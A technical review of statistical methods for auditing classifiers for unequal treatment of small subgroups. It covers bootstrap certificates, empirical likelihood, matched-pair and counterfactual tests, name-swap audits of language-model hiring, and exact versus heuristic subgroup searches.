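The guarantee extends to infinite collections with a finite VC dimension, such as halfspaces. But the auditor must then find the largest change over the whole collection in each resample, which is again a hard search problem.

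Simultaneous control makes the margins for small groups very wide. Their rates vary so much between resamples that a single margin shared by all groups would have to be huge. Cherian and Candès first address this by multiplying each group's change by roughly the square of its share of the population. They then have to divide by that square to get each group's margin. A group with 5% of the population therefore gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 50%, although sampling error alone would make it only about three times as wide.

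A rescaled version restores the normal relationship for groups above a chosen size, such as 1% of the population. Below that size, halving a group still quadruples its margin. Rescaling also widens the margins for the largest groups.

In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès audited a model that predicts a range for each case, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. They used 4,000 cases and checked 1,275 overlapping intervals of a single input, which ran from 0 to 5. They could say with 95% confidence that the predicted ranges contained the true value at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2, but for intervals of length 1 they could only guarantee at least 80.2%.

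Many acceptable groups will fail to get a certificate because there is too little data. In a simulation with known error rates, the rescaled method confirmed only 15% of the groups that met the standard when it had 100 cases and 74% when it had 1,600. Without rescaling, the figures were 4% and 38%.

Cherian and Candès apply a looser standard when they flag groups as having a disparity above a tolerance, because they consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate. They limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong.

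The auditor can keep the false discovery rate at 10% with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of m groups, a measure of how easily chance could explain its excess disparity, and ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest. The auditor then finds the last group in the ranking, at position k, whose p-value is at most 0.10 × k/m, and flags it and every group before it. With five groups and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the auditor flags the first three. If the auditor instead kept the chance of even one false flag to 10% by dividing that 10% equally among the groups, the limit for each would be 0.02 and the auditor would flag only the first two.

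The proof for flagging assumes that the auditor knows the target in advance and that either the groups do not overlap or the measure takes only two values. In 1,000 trials on Californian census data, the share of false flags stayed well below 10%, including in tests that broke these assumptions. For infinite collections, Cherian and Candès suggest using part of the data to define a short list of groups, for example with a regression tree, and testing those groups on the rest. mdfa uses its test set in the same way, but tests only one group.

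### Replacing the bootstrap with empirical likelihood

Resampling takes time, and Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, avoid it by measuring how far the auditor would have to reweight the data to make a disparity disappear. In the court example, the tool flagged 60 of the 200 people with S in G, or 30%, against 20% of all defendants. To bring the group's rate down to 20%, the auditor would have to count each flagged person as two thirds of a person and each of the others as eight sevenths. The test statistic is

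−2 × [60 ln(2/3) + 140 ln(8/7)] = 11.3.

If the group's true rate were 20%, this statistic would follow a chi-square distribution and exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 11.3 is strong evidence of a disparity. To test several groups at once, the auditor finds one set of weights that removes all the disparities and uses a threshold higher than 3.84.

In simulations with 2,000 cases, confidence regions designed to contain the true disparities 95% of the time did so in 93.7% to 95.1% of trials, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for Cherian and Candès's unscaled bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 cases, the simulations took 50 minutes with the bootstrap and 28 minutes with empirical likelihood. A variant that measures the reweighting by squared distance, which gives an explicit formula, took about two seconds.

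Tang and colleagues' method needs a finite list of groups, none of them vanishingly small. It certifies a model when the test fails to detect a disparity, so an auditor with very little data would certify almost any model. Its certificates are therefore weaker than those of Cherian and Candès, who certify a model only when the data show that the disparity is within the tolerance.

Tang and colleagues' Theorem 2 uses the same threshold whether the target is known in advance or estimated from the audit data, which cannot be right in general. Suppose the two groups are all women and all men, and the target is the average for everybody. If women are above the average in the sample, men must be below it, so there is only one independent comparison. The test still uses the threshold for two, which is 5.99 instead of 3.84. It would therefore reject a fair model about 1.4% of the time instead of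 5%, and would miss more real disparities. The effect is small when the groups make up only a small part of the population. The coverage simulations would not have revealed it because they used a known target.

### How small a group can be

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses different tests for large and small groups. It compares a group's outcome rate with the rate for everyone else, using four counts: people with and without the outcome, inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the difference between the rates by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a bell curve.

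If any count is below 30, they use a Bayesian estimate instead. They first treat all combinations of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible, then update this with the counts and draw many combinations from the updated distribution. The middle 95% of the differences in these draws form a credible interval, and they report a violation if that interval excludes zero.

A Wald test can greatly underestimate uncertainty in tiny groups. Ferrara and colleagues give an example from American census data with a group of only two people, where the classifier predicted a high income for neither. The group's estimated rate is zero with no apparent variation, so the 95% Wald interval for the difference runs only from −0.204 to −0.192. The bootstrap gives the same interval because resampling two identical outcomes always produces the same rate. The Bayesian interval runs from −0.190 to 0.488,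 which better reflects the uncertainty of a sample of two.

The cut-off of 30 is a rule of thumb, but its value made little difference on these data. Across all groups and 20 splits, Ferrara and colleagues found 1,097 violations whether the cut-off was 20, 30 or 40, and 1,159 with a cut-off of 1.

They also worked out how small a group can be for a test at the 5% level to detect a violation. If a classifier gives the bad outcome to 30% of the population, a group of ten needs at least six bad outcomes to count as disadvantaged. It needs eight if the general rate is 40%, and nine if it is 50%. At a general rate of 90%, a group needs at least 35 members to show a violation, even if all of them get the bad outcome.

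The figure of 35 is easy to check. If each person has a 90% chance of the bad outcome, the chance that all 35 get it is about 2.5%, the limit in each direction for a two-sided 5% test. These limits apply to a single group. An auditor who tested 1,000 groups and divided the 5% equally among them would need about 101 people, all with the bad outcome.

### Ratios and differences

Cherian and Candès define disparity as a difference, as do Tang and colleagues, while multi-differential fairness uses a ratio. Ferrara and colleagues also concentrate on differences, but their theory covers any smooth function of the four probabilities, including a ratio of rates. The Bayesian version is just as flexible, because the auditor can calculate a ratio for each draw. Ferrara and colleagues have not tested the ratio version on data.

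To use their test for a like-for-like comparison, the auditor would compare people with and without S inside a sub-population. In G, the four counts are 60, 140, 20 and 180. Because the count of 20 is below 30, even this group of 400 would require the Bayesian estimate.

An auditor can also use a difference method to test a ratio against a fixed limit. If p is the flag rate for people with S and q is the rate for the rest, p/q is greater than 2 exactly when p − 2q is positive. In a balanced group, the auditor can score each flagged person with S as 2, each flagged person without S as −4, and everyone else as 0. The average score is then p − 2q. In G, it is (60 × 2 − 20 × 4)/400, or 0.10, which matches 30% minus twice 10%.

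With these scores, Cherian and Candès's bootstrap could certify that no group in a collection has a ratio above 2. But the data would have to be balanced already, because their guarantee does not allow for errors in estimated weights like mdfa's. Their proof for flagging also would not cover overlapping groups, because the scores take three values instead of two.

### When the auditor can choose queries

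So far, the auditor has had a fixed file of cases. An auditor who can choose which cases to submit to the classifier may need fewer, because some cases are more informative than others. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies this approach for k groups defined in advance by a protected attribute. It measures the largest difference in outcome rates between any two groups. In each query, the auditor submits one person from every group and learns only how their outcomes differ.

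Ajarra and Basu compare this with two simpler approaches. Reconstructing the classifier and auditing the copy takes a number of queries of the order of d/ε², where d is the complexity of the family of models that the classifier comes from. Estimating each group's rate directly takes the order of k/ε². For their own method, the number is at most of the order of

(DS + log(4/δ)) / ε,

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, unrelated to the fairness bound, and DS is the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, which plays the part of the VC dimension for comparisons between groups.

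The gain comes from dividing by ε instead of ε². With an error of 0.01, a 5% chance of failure, two groups and a complexity of 10 on both measures, the formulas give about 1,440 queries for the new method, 20,000 for direct estimation and 100,000 for reconstruction. These figures leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so they show only the rough scale. If DS were several hundred, direct estimation could need fewer queries.

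Ajarra and Basu also prove a lower bound on the number of queries. The bound depends partly on the star number, which is roughly the number of queries that may each be the only one to reveal a particular difference between two candidate models. If the star number is large, any method needs at least 48 queries to achieve the same error and chance of failure.

The saving requires the classifier to belong to a known family of models, which an auditor of a proprietary tool may not be able to assume. The bounds also do not cover a search for the worst-treated sub-population. In the court example, the method would compare all defendants with S to all those without, and find flag rates of 21% and 19%. Ajarra and Basu propose profiles that show how the difference varies with a single feature, such as income, and a profile of criminal history might lead an auditor to G. An auditor who already suspected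 G could also test the classifier only on people with no previous convictions.

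## Controlled experiments: planted violations and matched pairs

An auditor of a real classifier has no list of the people it treated unfairly, so nobody can check whether the audit found the right group. To get around this, some researchers plant a fault in a classifier and see whether the audit finds it. Others form pairs of similar people and compare their outcomes.

### mdfa on a planted violation

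Gitiaux and Rangwala tested mdfa on 5,000 artificial people with two features, x₁ and x₂, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve. The chance of having S depended on these features, and a setting μ controlled how strongly. At μ = 0 the data are balanced. The main tests used μ = 0.2. (The printed formula for the chance of having S can exceed 1, probably because of a misprinted sign.)

The classifier started as a logistic regression that gives the outcome to people for whom x₁ + x₂ is above roughly zero. Gitiaux and Rangwala then changed its decisions for people it had refused inside the circle x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Those with S now always got the outcome, while those without S got it with probability 1 − ν. The violation therefore lies in the half of the circle where x₁ + x₂ is negative, and the treatment ratio there is 1/(1 − ν). They varied delta from 0 to 3. At 3, only 5% of people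 without S in that half of the circle get the outcome.

These deltas cover only one of the two outcomes. The altered classifier refuses nobody with S in the half circle, so the ratio for refusals is zero whenever ν is above zero, and its logarithm is infinite. Under the full definition, the worst-case violation would be infinite if the group met the alpha condition.

With a Gaussian-kernel support vector machine as the learner, mdfa's estimates of delta were unbiased over the whole range and moved towards the true value from round to round. Unbiased estimates are right on average, but the estimate from a single audit can still be inaccurate.

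The experiment also compared mdfa's learned weights with no weights and with the exact weights, which Gitiaux and Rangwala could calculate because they had created the data. Only the learned weights gave unbiased estimates of gamma at every level of imbalance. Without weights, mdfa counted the link between S and the features as unequal treatment. The exact weights also did badly, which Gitiaux and Rangwala attribute to high variance. However, earlier experiments with exact weights had given mixed results, and matching is very easy with only two features.

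A linear support vector machine and a random forest also recovered delta. This is surprising for the linear one because no straight line can cut out a half circle, but the design may explain it. Outside the circle, nobody with a negative x₁ + x₂ gets the outcome, with or without S. Adding all these people to the half circle lowers both rates in the same proportion and leaves the ratio unchanged. A learner that selected everyone below the line would therefore report the correct delta for a group two and a half times too large. The test compared deltas rather than group members, so it is weak evidence that mdfa finds the right people.

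The planted group was also easy to find. The half circle contains about 20% of the population, and at a treatment ratio of 3, selecting it raises agreement with SY by about 13 percentage points, compared with only two for G in the court example. It was the only violation, it had a simple shape, and the auditor had access to both features that defined it. An auditor of court records may have to search dozens of features for a much smaller group, perhaps next to a larger group with a milder disparity.

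### The conditional bias scan

Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, planted violations in randomly chosen groups and measured how much of each group an audit recovered. Their method, the conditional bias scan, compares people with S to similar people without S, as mdfa does, but it also requires data on what later happened to each person, such as whether a defendant reoffended. One version of the scan checks for separation by testing whether S affects predictions among people with the same outcome. Another checks for sufficiency by testing whether S affects outcomes among people with the same prediction.

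The scan first estimates how often the classifier would flag each person with S if it treated them like comparable people without S. It learns this from the people without S, giving more weight to those whose features are typical of people with S. The score of a group G is then

F(G) = the largest value over q of Σ [Iᵢ ln q − ln(1 − Îᵢ + qÎᵢ)],

where the sum covers the people with S in G. Iᵢ is 1 if the classifier flagged person i and 0 otherwise, Îᵢ is the estimated chance of a flag under equal treatment, and q is the factor by which S multiplies the odds of a flag. A high score means that unequal treatment explains the flags much better than equal treatment does.

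Suppose that none of the 4,000 defendants in the court example reoffended, so every flag was a mistake. The tool flagged 60 of the 200 people with S in G, against an expected rate of 10%. The best q is 3.9 and the score is 30.7. For all 2,000 people with S, the best q is only 1.13 and the score is 2.5. The score is therefore higher for G, whereas gamma was 0.005 for both. But the score also increases with group size, so a group of ten with six flags and the same expected rate would score only 7.5, although its disparity is twice that in G. The scan searches for the strongest statistical evidence of unequal treatment, while mdfa searches for the highest ratio.

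The scan defines groups by lists of permitted values, such as "aged under 25 or 25 to 45, and charged with a felony". An attribute with 20 values has more than a million possible lists, but the scan needs to check at most 39. For a fixed q, the score is a sum over people, so the best list includes exactly the values that contribute a positive amount. As q increases, each value's contribution switches from negative to positive at most once and back at most once, so 20 values have at most 40 switching points. There are at most 39 intervals between these points, and the best list stays the same throughout each interval.

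With several attributes, the scan improves one list at a time while holding the others fixed, and stops when no change raises the score. The resulting group can be better only than similar groups, so the scan restarts many times from random groups. To judge significance, it shuffles S among the people many times, repeating the whole search and recording the highest score each time. The auditor can then see how often chance produces a score as high as the real one. But shuffling also breaks any link between S and the features, so the shuffled data is easier to balance than the real data. The test may therefore be too lenient when the scan estimates the expected rates badly.

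Boxer and colleagues took people's features from a real court file and simulated the outcomes and predictions. In each of 100 data sets, they randomly chose a protected class and then a group within it, usually defined by two attributes. They planted a bias by raising the group's predicted log-odds or lowering its true log-odds. A shift of 1 moves a probability of 50% up to 73% or down to 27%. They measured detection accuracy by dividing the number of people in both the planted and detected groups by the number in at least one of them. Two groups of 100 that share 50 members would score 50/150, or 33%.

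All versions of the scan were more accurate than two other methods: GerryFair, auditing software based on work by Kearns and colleagues, and Multiaccuracy Boost, which repeatedly finds and corrects groups with inaccurate predictions. Those two methods were nearly as accurate only when the bias affected the entire protected class. Every method generally became less accurate as the planted groups were defined by more attributes.

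The simulations gave the scan an advantage because the planted groups were the kind it searches for. GerryFair uses linear regressions and compares each group with the overall error rate instead of with similar people outside the protected class. Boxer and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not follow neat lists of values. They also did not test mdfa, so the simulations do not show which like-for-like search is better.

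Another simulation raised a group's true risk and its predicted risk by the same amount, so the predictions stayed accurate. The separation scans still reported a violation, because the higher predictions pushed more of the group's members who never reoffend over the threshold for a flag. The sufficiency scans reported none. An auditor therefore has to decide before the search whether such a difference counts as unfair.

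### Testing whether S still predicts a ranking

CONDOR, the ranking audit in Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, tests the whole ranking at once instead of searching for a group. It predicts each person's position and S separately from the features, then measures whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. It uses kernels, so the relationships can be nonlinear. The score runs from 0, meaning no remaining relationship, to 1. The auditor then models how S depends on the features and uses that model to draw 1,000 artificial versions of S. These have roughly the same link to the features as the real S but no further link to the ranking. If fewer than 5% of them score as high as the real S, the auditor concludes that the ranking depends on S in some way that the features do not explain.

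In experiments with 1,000 artificial people, Ferrara and his co-authors mixed a score based on the features with a score based on S and varied the share of each. CONDOR raised no false alarms when S had no direct influence, and it generally detected the influence when S had some. Partial distance correlation, an older test, reported a dependence in almost every case. They also replaced S with random noise in two real data sets. CONDOR correctly found no dependence, while partial distance correlation and another kernel-based test both reported one.

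One part of the artificial test is hard to interpret. Under the thesis's formula, the features contain no information about S at one end of the scale, but the discussion of the results treats that end as the case where they reveal S completely. The correct verdicts for these two cases are opposite whenever S influences the ranking.

CONDOR can also miss differences in treatment that cancel out across the population, which matters for small groups. The invented lender described earlier approves 40% of women and 80% of men with short credit histories, and the reverse for long ones. Women are therefore 20 percentage points below the average for their credit history in one half of the population and 20 points above it in the other. CONDOR's score depends on the average relationship over everyone, so these differences cancel and the score is close to zero. The thesis contains a proof that the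 score is zero when S adds nothing, but S can still add something when the score is zero. The artificial experiments could not reveal this problem, because S affected everyone's score by the same rule. An auditor could avoid it by running CONDOR separately on each history group, but would first have to suspect that credit history mattered.

### FlipTest and statistical counterparts

The simplest way to test whether a classifier would treat a woman differently if she were a man is to change "female" to "male" in her record and rerun the classifier. This test reveals nothing if the classifier doesn't use sex as an input but relies on a feature related to sex. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) instead changes the whole record by mapping each woman to a plausible male counterpart.

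They choose the counterparts by optimal transport, which pairs members of two groups so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The auditor still has to choose a similarity measure to define that distance. An exact pairing can also change drastically when a few people in the sample change. FlipTest therefore trains a neural network to turn women's records into records that resemble men's while changing each one as little as possible.

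The auditor then collects two sets of women, those who get the job when their male counterparts do not and those who miss out when their counterparts get it. With equal numbers of women and men and an exact pairing, the two sets are the same size if and only if the classifier hires women and men at the same rate (aggregate parity). If both sets are large, the equal totals may hide unequal treatment of smaller groups. Black and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial hiring model that aims to hire men and women at equal rates. The women who did better than their counterparts had much longer hair than the women who did worse.

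To measure how many differences the neural network creates by mistake, Black and colleagues mapped one set of 10,000 people onto another from the same distribution. An exact method with unlimited data would produce no differences, but FlipTest found 167 in one direction and 148 in the other. They reported each as about 3% of the data, although 167 out of 10,000 would be only 1.7%.

They also planted a bias in a classifier built on Chicago police data. It flagged people as high risk when

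−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65,

with both features measured in standard deviations from their averages. Black subjects had more narcotics arrests on average, although the correlation with race was only 0.12. Of the 3,683 black subjects whom the classifier flagged, 1,290 (35%) had white counterparts whom it did not flag. Only four differences went the other way. When FlipTest ranked the features by how much they changed between these people and their counterparts, narcotics arrests came first, so it correctly identified the planted source of the bias.

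An mdfa audit that included age and narcotics arrests would find no violation here, because the classifier treats black and white people with the same age and narcotics arrests identically, like the lender that relied only on credit history. FlipTest reports a difference because a black subject's counterpart often has fewer arrests. Whether that difference is discrimination depends on whether narcotics arrests are a fair basis for the decision, and Black and colleagues recommend asking an expert in the field.

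Counterparts can also mislead when the two groups are very different. Among people with high risk scores in the original data, the white subjects were nearly all young, while the black subjects varied more in age. FlipTest had to give some older black subjects younger white counterparts, whom the classifier flagged because of their age. This produced 102 differences that seemed to favour black subjects.

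Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, use optimal transport without building a counterpart from another group. The auditor has to supply a function that measures how similar two people are. The method then makes small changes to people's features, as judged by that function, and measures how much worse the model's performance can become. A large drop suggests that the model treats similar people differently. The ordinary bootstrap can give the wrong margin of error for this measure, so they use modified versions.

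### Identical applications with different names

Auditors can easily give a language model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which can suggest race or sex. Economists had long tested employers this way, by sending out matching CVs under different names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 language models act as hiring managers. They wrote four pairs of applications for each of 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically black name and the other a typically white name. The model saw one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a telephone interview. The researchers turned off random variation in the answers.

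GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, selected applicants with white names for interviews 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with black names. It gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs only the white applicant got an interview, and in 443 only the black applicant did. An earlier field experiment found a smaller gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters at 108 large companies.

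None of the 13 newer models, from 2024 to April 2026, significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, with the largest gap in Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of these nine results remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap for race or sex.

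These averages can still hide opposite treatment in different jobs. If the 443 pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the black applicant were mostly for one kind of work, black applicants might have an advantage there and a larger disadvantage elsewhere. An auditor could use the job advertisements as audited features and search for the group of jobs with the most unequal treatment. Some pairs may differ only by chance, because the model's output changes erratically with any change of name. Pairs with two white names would show how often that happens.

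*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' race or sex did. A finding from yes-or-no questions may therefore not hold for a company that asks the same model for a ranked shortlist.

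### What each kind of comparison can reveal

Changing one input can show causation. If a model accepts an application but rejects it when only the name is changed, the name caused the rejection, and the vendor cannot blame a feature the auditor didn't record. A matched comparison leaves that explanation open. But a name may also suggest social class or age, so the model is not necessarily responding to race.

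A test that changes only one input can miss discrimination through other features related to S, because those features stay the same. For example, language models can discriminate on the basis of dialect alone, which a test that changed only the name at the top of a letter would miss. The table uses three invented lenders to show how the tests can disagree. Its like-for-like audit uses credit history as the only audited feature, while FlipTest uses all the lender's inputs.

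| Lender | Changing race only | Like-for-like audit | FlipTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks down black applicants directly | Difference | Difference | Difference |
| Ignores race but marks down mostly black districts | No difference | Difference | Difference |
| Uses only credit history, which is shorter on average for black applicants | No difference | No difference | Difference |

Changing an attribute can also produce an unrealistic record. A record that lists a man at a women's college may resemble nothing in the training data, in which case we learn little from the classifier's output about how it treats real applicants. Changing the name on a CV largely avoids this problem, because almost any name can go with any work history. Matching avoids it by comparing real people, and FlipTest tries to generate realistic ones.

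An auditor who has only a file of past decisions can match people but cannot submit altered records. An auditor with access to the classifier can do both, first using mdfa to find a suspicious group and then changing S for its members. If their outcomes change, the classifier is using S itself. If not, the disparity must come from another input that differs between people with and without S, and the auditor can start looking for it in that group's records.

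## Tests on public data sets and repaired classifiers

Developers can repair a classifier so that its outcome rates are nearly equal across large groups. Gitiaux and Rangwala tested whether such repairs also protect smaller groups by running mdfa on classifiers they had trained on three public data sets.

Adult covers 48,840 people from an American census, and the classifier predicts whether each earns less than $50,000 a year. German credit covers 1,000 borrowers, and the classifier predicts who is a bad credit risk. The sensitive attribute in both is sex. Crimes covers 1,994 American communities, and the classifier predicts which are in the top 30% for violent crime. Its sensitive attribute, S, marks communities where at least 20% of residents are black. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, date Adult to 1994, Crimes to 1995 and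 German credit to 1973–1975.

### Two repairs for aggregate parity

On each data set, Gitiaux and Rangwala compared a plain logistic regression with two repaired versions. One repair, which Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, changes the data before training. It gives each feature the same distribution in both groups but preserves each person's rank within their own group. In Adult, women work 36 hours a week on average and men work 42. If the two distributions had the same shape, the repaired data would show the same hours for a woman who works 36 and a man who works 42.

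The other repair, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2018, retrains the classifier many times and adjusts the penalty for each kind of error until outcome rates in the two groups are close.

Either repair can conflict with treating people with similar features alike. Feldman and colleagues' repair can give a woman who works 42 hours the same adjusted hours as a man who works 48, so she may do better than a man who also works 42. A repair can therefore reduce unequal treatment of women but create some for men. Gitiaux and Rangwala report ratios in only one direction, so their results would not show this.

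### Worst ratios before and after repair

The table gives the average worst treatment ratio in the test data over 100 random 70/30 splits, its standard deviation across splits, and the ratio for the whole population.

| Data set | Repair | Worst treatment ratio | Standard deviation | Aggregate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 1.88 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| Adult | Data | 1.44 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
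| Adult | Training | 1.60 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| German credit | None | 1.26 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| German credit | Data | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| German credit | Training | 1.04 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Crimes | None | 5.76 | 3.16 | 1.0 |
| Crimes | Data | 5.74 | 2.19 | 1.0 |
| Crimes | Training | 5.24 | 0.89 | 1.0 |

After repair, the Adult classifiers predict low income at almost the same rate for women and men overall. But in the worst group, they still predict it 44% to 60% more often for women than for men. On the Crimes data set, the repairs hardly change the worst ratio.

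### The women in the worst Adult group

The March 2019 version of the paper describes the worst group in Adult, but *mdfa*, the published version, does not. Before repair, the women in this group are on average 50 years old, work 45 hours a week and have 13.7 years of education. Women in the data as a whole are on average 37 years old, work 36 hours and have 10.1 years of education. After the training repair, the worst group has a similar profile, but its women work 49 hours.

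Arithmetic partly explains why the worst-treated women are well educated and work long hours. The classifier can't predict low income for more than 100% of women, so a ratio of 1.88 is possible only in groups where it predicts low income for at most 53% of men. That rules out most groups of young or less educated people, where the classifier would predict low income for nearly all men.

Those groups could still have large disparities in the opposite outcome. Suppose a classifier predicts low income for 95% of women and 80% of men in some group. The low-income ratio is only 1.19, but men are four times as likely as women to get a high-income prediction. The test reports only the low-income ratio, so the worst-case violation across both outcomes may be larger and affect different women.

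mdfa seems to have found much the same kind of group each time. The average years of education varied by only 0.04 between splits and the average age by about a year, although any two training sets share about 70% of their members.

The men and women in the group are not perfectly matched. Gitiaux and Rangwala write that the men work the same hours, but in their figures the men work about three hours more before repair and two hours more after it. The three-hour gap probably explains only a small part of the ratio of 1.88. The averages they report for occupation also appear to be computed from arbitrary category codes, so two groups with the same average could do completely different jobs.

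Gitiaux and Rangwala do not report the classifier's inputs, so the source of the disparity is unclear. If the classifier used only the audited features, men and women who share those features would get the same predictions, and any perfectly balanced group would have a ratio of 1. So the classifier must have used sex or some unaudited feature, unless the balancing was poor. Marital status is one candidate, because Adult records it and Gitiaux and Rangwala's description of the group does not mention it.

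### How strong the evidence is

Gitiaux and Rangwala call the ratios after repair "significantly larger than one". That is doubtful for German credit, where the ratios are only 1.3 and 0.2 standard deviations above 1. They are 1.4 and 2.4 standard deviations above 1 in Adult, and 2.2 and 4.8 in Crimes.

If mdfa returned the same group on every split, the sampling error of the average would be roughly two thirds of the spread between splits, which is not itself a margin of error. On that assumption, chance alone is unlikely to explain the Adult and Crimes ratios, but it could explain both German ratios after repair.

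A German test set has only 300 people, about 93 of them women. Suppose the worst group included 100 of these people, 31 of them women, and the classifier predicted bad credit for 30% of each sex. The 95% interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would then run from about half to about twice the true value.

The reported spread of 0.08 after the data repair is surprisingly small for so few people. Even if the group included all 300 people, a 30% rate of bad-credit predictions would make the ratio vary by about 0.16 between splits. The spread may be smaller because Gitiaux and Rangwala measured the ratio for good credit, which is more common and therefore gives a steadier result.

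The aggregate ratios are also hard to explain. *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025) reports that 88.6% of women and 68.8% of men in Adult have low incomes, a ratio of 1.29. Gitiaux and Rangwala report a ratio of only 1.08 for the unrepaired classifier's predictions. A classifier need not reproduce the ratio in the data, but *Ex-Ante Assessment of Discrimination in Dataset* (Vasquez, Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2022) reports a gap of 35 percentage points between men and women for another logistic regression trained on Adult. That gap implies a low-income ratio of at least 1.54.

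In Crimes, the aggregate ratio is 1.0 even before repair, which would mean the repairs had nothing to correct. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, found a strong racial pattern in the errors of an unrepaired classifier trained on the same data. Equal overall rates are possible despite this pattern but would be a coincidence. Perhaps Gitiaux and Rangwala calculated the aggregate ratios after rebalancing, which would remove differences due to the audited features, but their formula includes no weights and they do not comment on the figures. If they rebalanced first, the aggregate column would not show whether the repairs had achieved aggregate parity.

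Another reason for particular caution with the Crimes ratios is that the data set has more than 120 features for 1,994 communities, and each test set has only about 600. Gitiaux and Rangwala do not list the features they audited. Some features describe a community's racial make-up, and including them would leave mdfa with almost no comparable communities on either side of the 20% line. Even without them, good matches on so many features would be hard to find.

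They also leave out the size of each worst group, the two rates behind each ratio and the value of alpha, so readers cannot tell how many predictions each ratio depends on.

### Other tests of repaired classifiers

Kearns and colleagues provide better evidence that repairs for large groups can miss small ones. They tested Agarwal and colleagues' repair on Crimes, two educational data sets, and a sample of 2,021 people from Adult. They equalised false positive rates for one sensitive attribute at a time, such as race or sex, and then searched for unfairly treated groups defined by several attributes.

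On three of the four data sets, classifiers that equalised rates for single attributes had much larger subgroup violations than classifiers that Kearns and colleagues had trained to limit those violations directly. The exception was the law school records, where equalising these rates also protected the subgroups. Equalising them usually reduced subgroup violations somewhat.

Directly limiting the gaps between groups reduced accuracy. On the Crimes data set, Kearns and colleagues cut the largest gap in false positive rates, weighted by group size, from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, this is equivalent to cutting a 26-point difference in false positive rates to less than five points. They measured these results on the training data, so results on new cases could be worse.

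This was an intersectional comparison, so it does not directly confirm the like-for-like disparities that mdfa found. Xue and colleagues came closer to a like-for-like test by making small changes to defendants' features when they audited classifiers that predict reoffending, including some designed for group fairness. Their test still flagged one of the group-fair classifiers because its decisions depended heavily on race.

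### Comparing a fast search with an exact one

These searches may not find the worst group. Kearns and colleagues' GerryFair software uses a shortcut that assigns each person a cost for being in the group and a cost for being outside it, fits a linear regression to each, and puts people in the group when the predicted cost of being in it is lower. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the largest violation it finds is only a lower bound on the largest that exists.

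They checked the shortcut on Crimes by brute force, but only in a very easy case with two attributes, the percentages of black and white residents. They tried about 400 groups in every round of training. After 1,301 rounds, none had a weighted gap above 0.0028, so the shortcut had not hidden a large violation.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, by Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, reports a harder test, comparing GerryFair with an exact solver. Mixed-integer optimisation finds the best value of a linear formula when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The solver has a yes-or-no variable for each condition a rule could include, such as "female" or "over 60". Linear constraints ensure that a person belongs to the group only if they meet every condition in the rule.

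The solver divides the possible rules into batches and calculates an upper limit on the violation in each batch. If that limit is below the largest violation found so far, the solver can skip the batch. Once no batches remain, it has proved that no permitted group has a larger violation.

The comparison used five data sets from the 2018 American Community Survey in California. They have 4 to 12 protected attributes, which define 1,229 to 56,008,799 groups. For each data set, Němeček and colleagues drew five samples of 50,000 people and gave the solver 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours. They audited the true answers in the data, such as whether someone had a high income, as if a perfect classifier had predicted them.

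For groups defined by lists of conditions, the solver found the worst group and proved that no other was worse. Ten minutes was enough to get the same results. A computer that checked a million rules a second could check 56 million in about a minute, so an auditor may not need a solver for rules of this kind.

GerryFair searches halfspaces, which cannot be listed in this way. In the time allowed, the solver did not prove that it had found the worst halfspace, but it consistently found groups with notably larger weighted gaps than GerryFair did. An audit with GerryFair could therefore pass data that violate the chosen limit.

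The comparison favored the solver, because it started from GerryFair's answer or from a logistic regression. Still, any improvement on GerryFair's answer shows that GerryFair had missed a worse group. Němeček and colleagues also ran the solver for up to 24 hours on the complete data sets, the largest of which has 378,817 people. The solver usually outperformed GerryFair again. It typically came close to its final result within minutes, but took about 1.3 hours to outperform GerryFair on the largest data set.

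The exact search also produced clearer groups when it used lists of conditions. In data on travel times to work, the worst such group was white women. The worst halfspace the solver found was defined by a formula with 18 weights.

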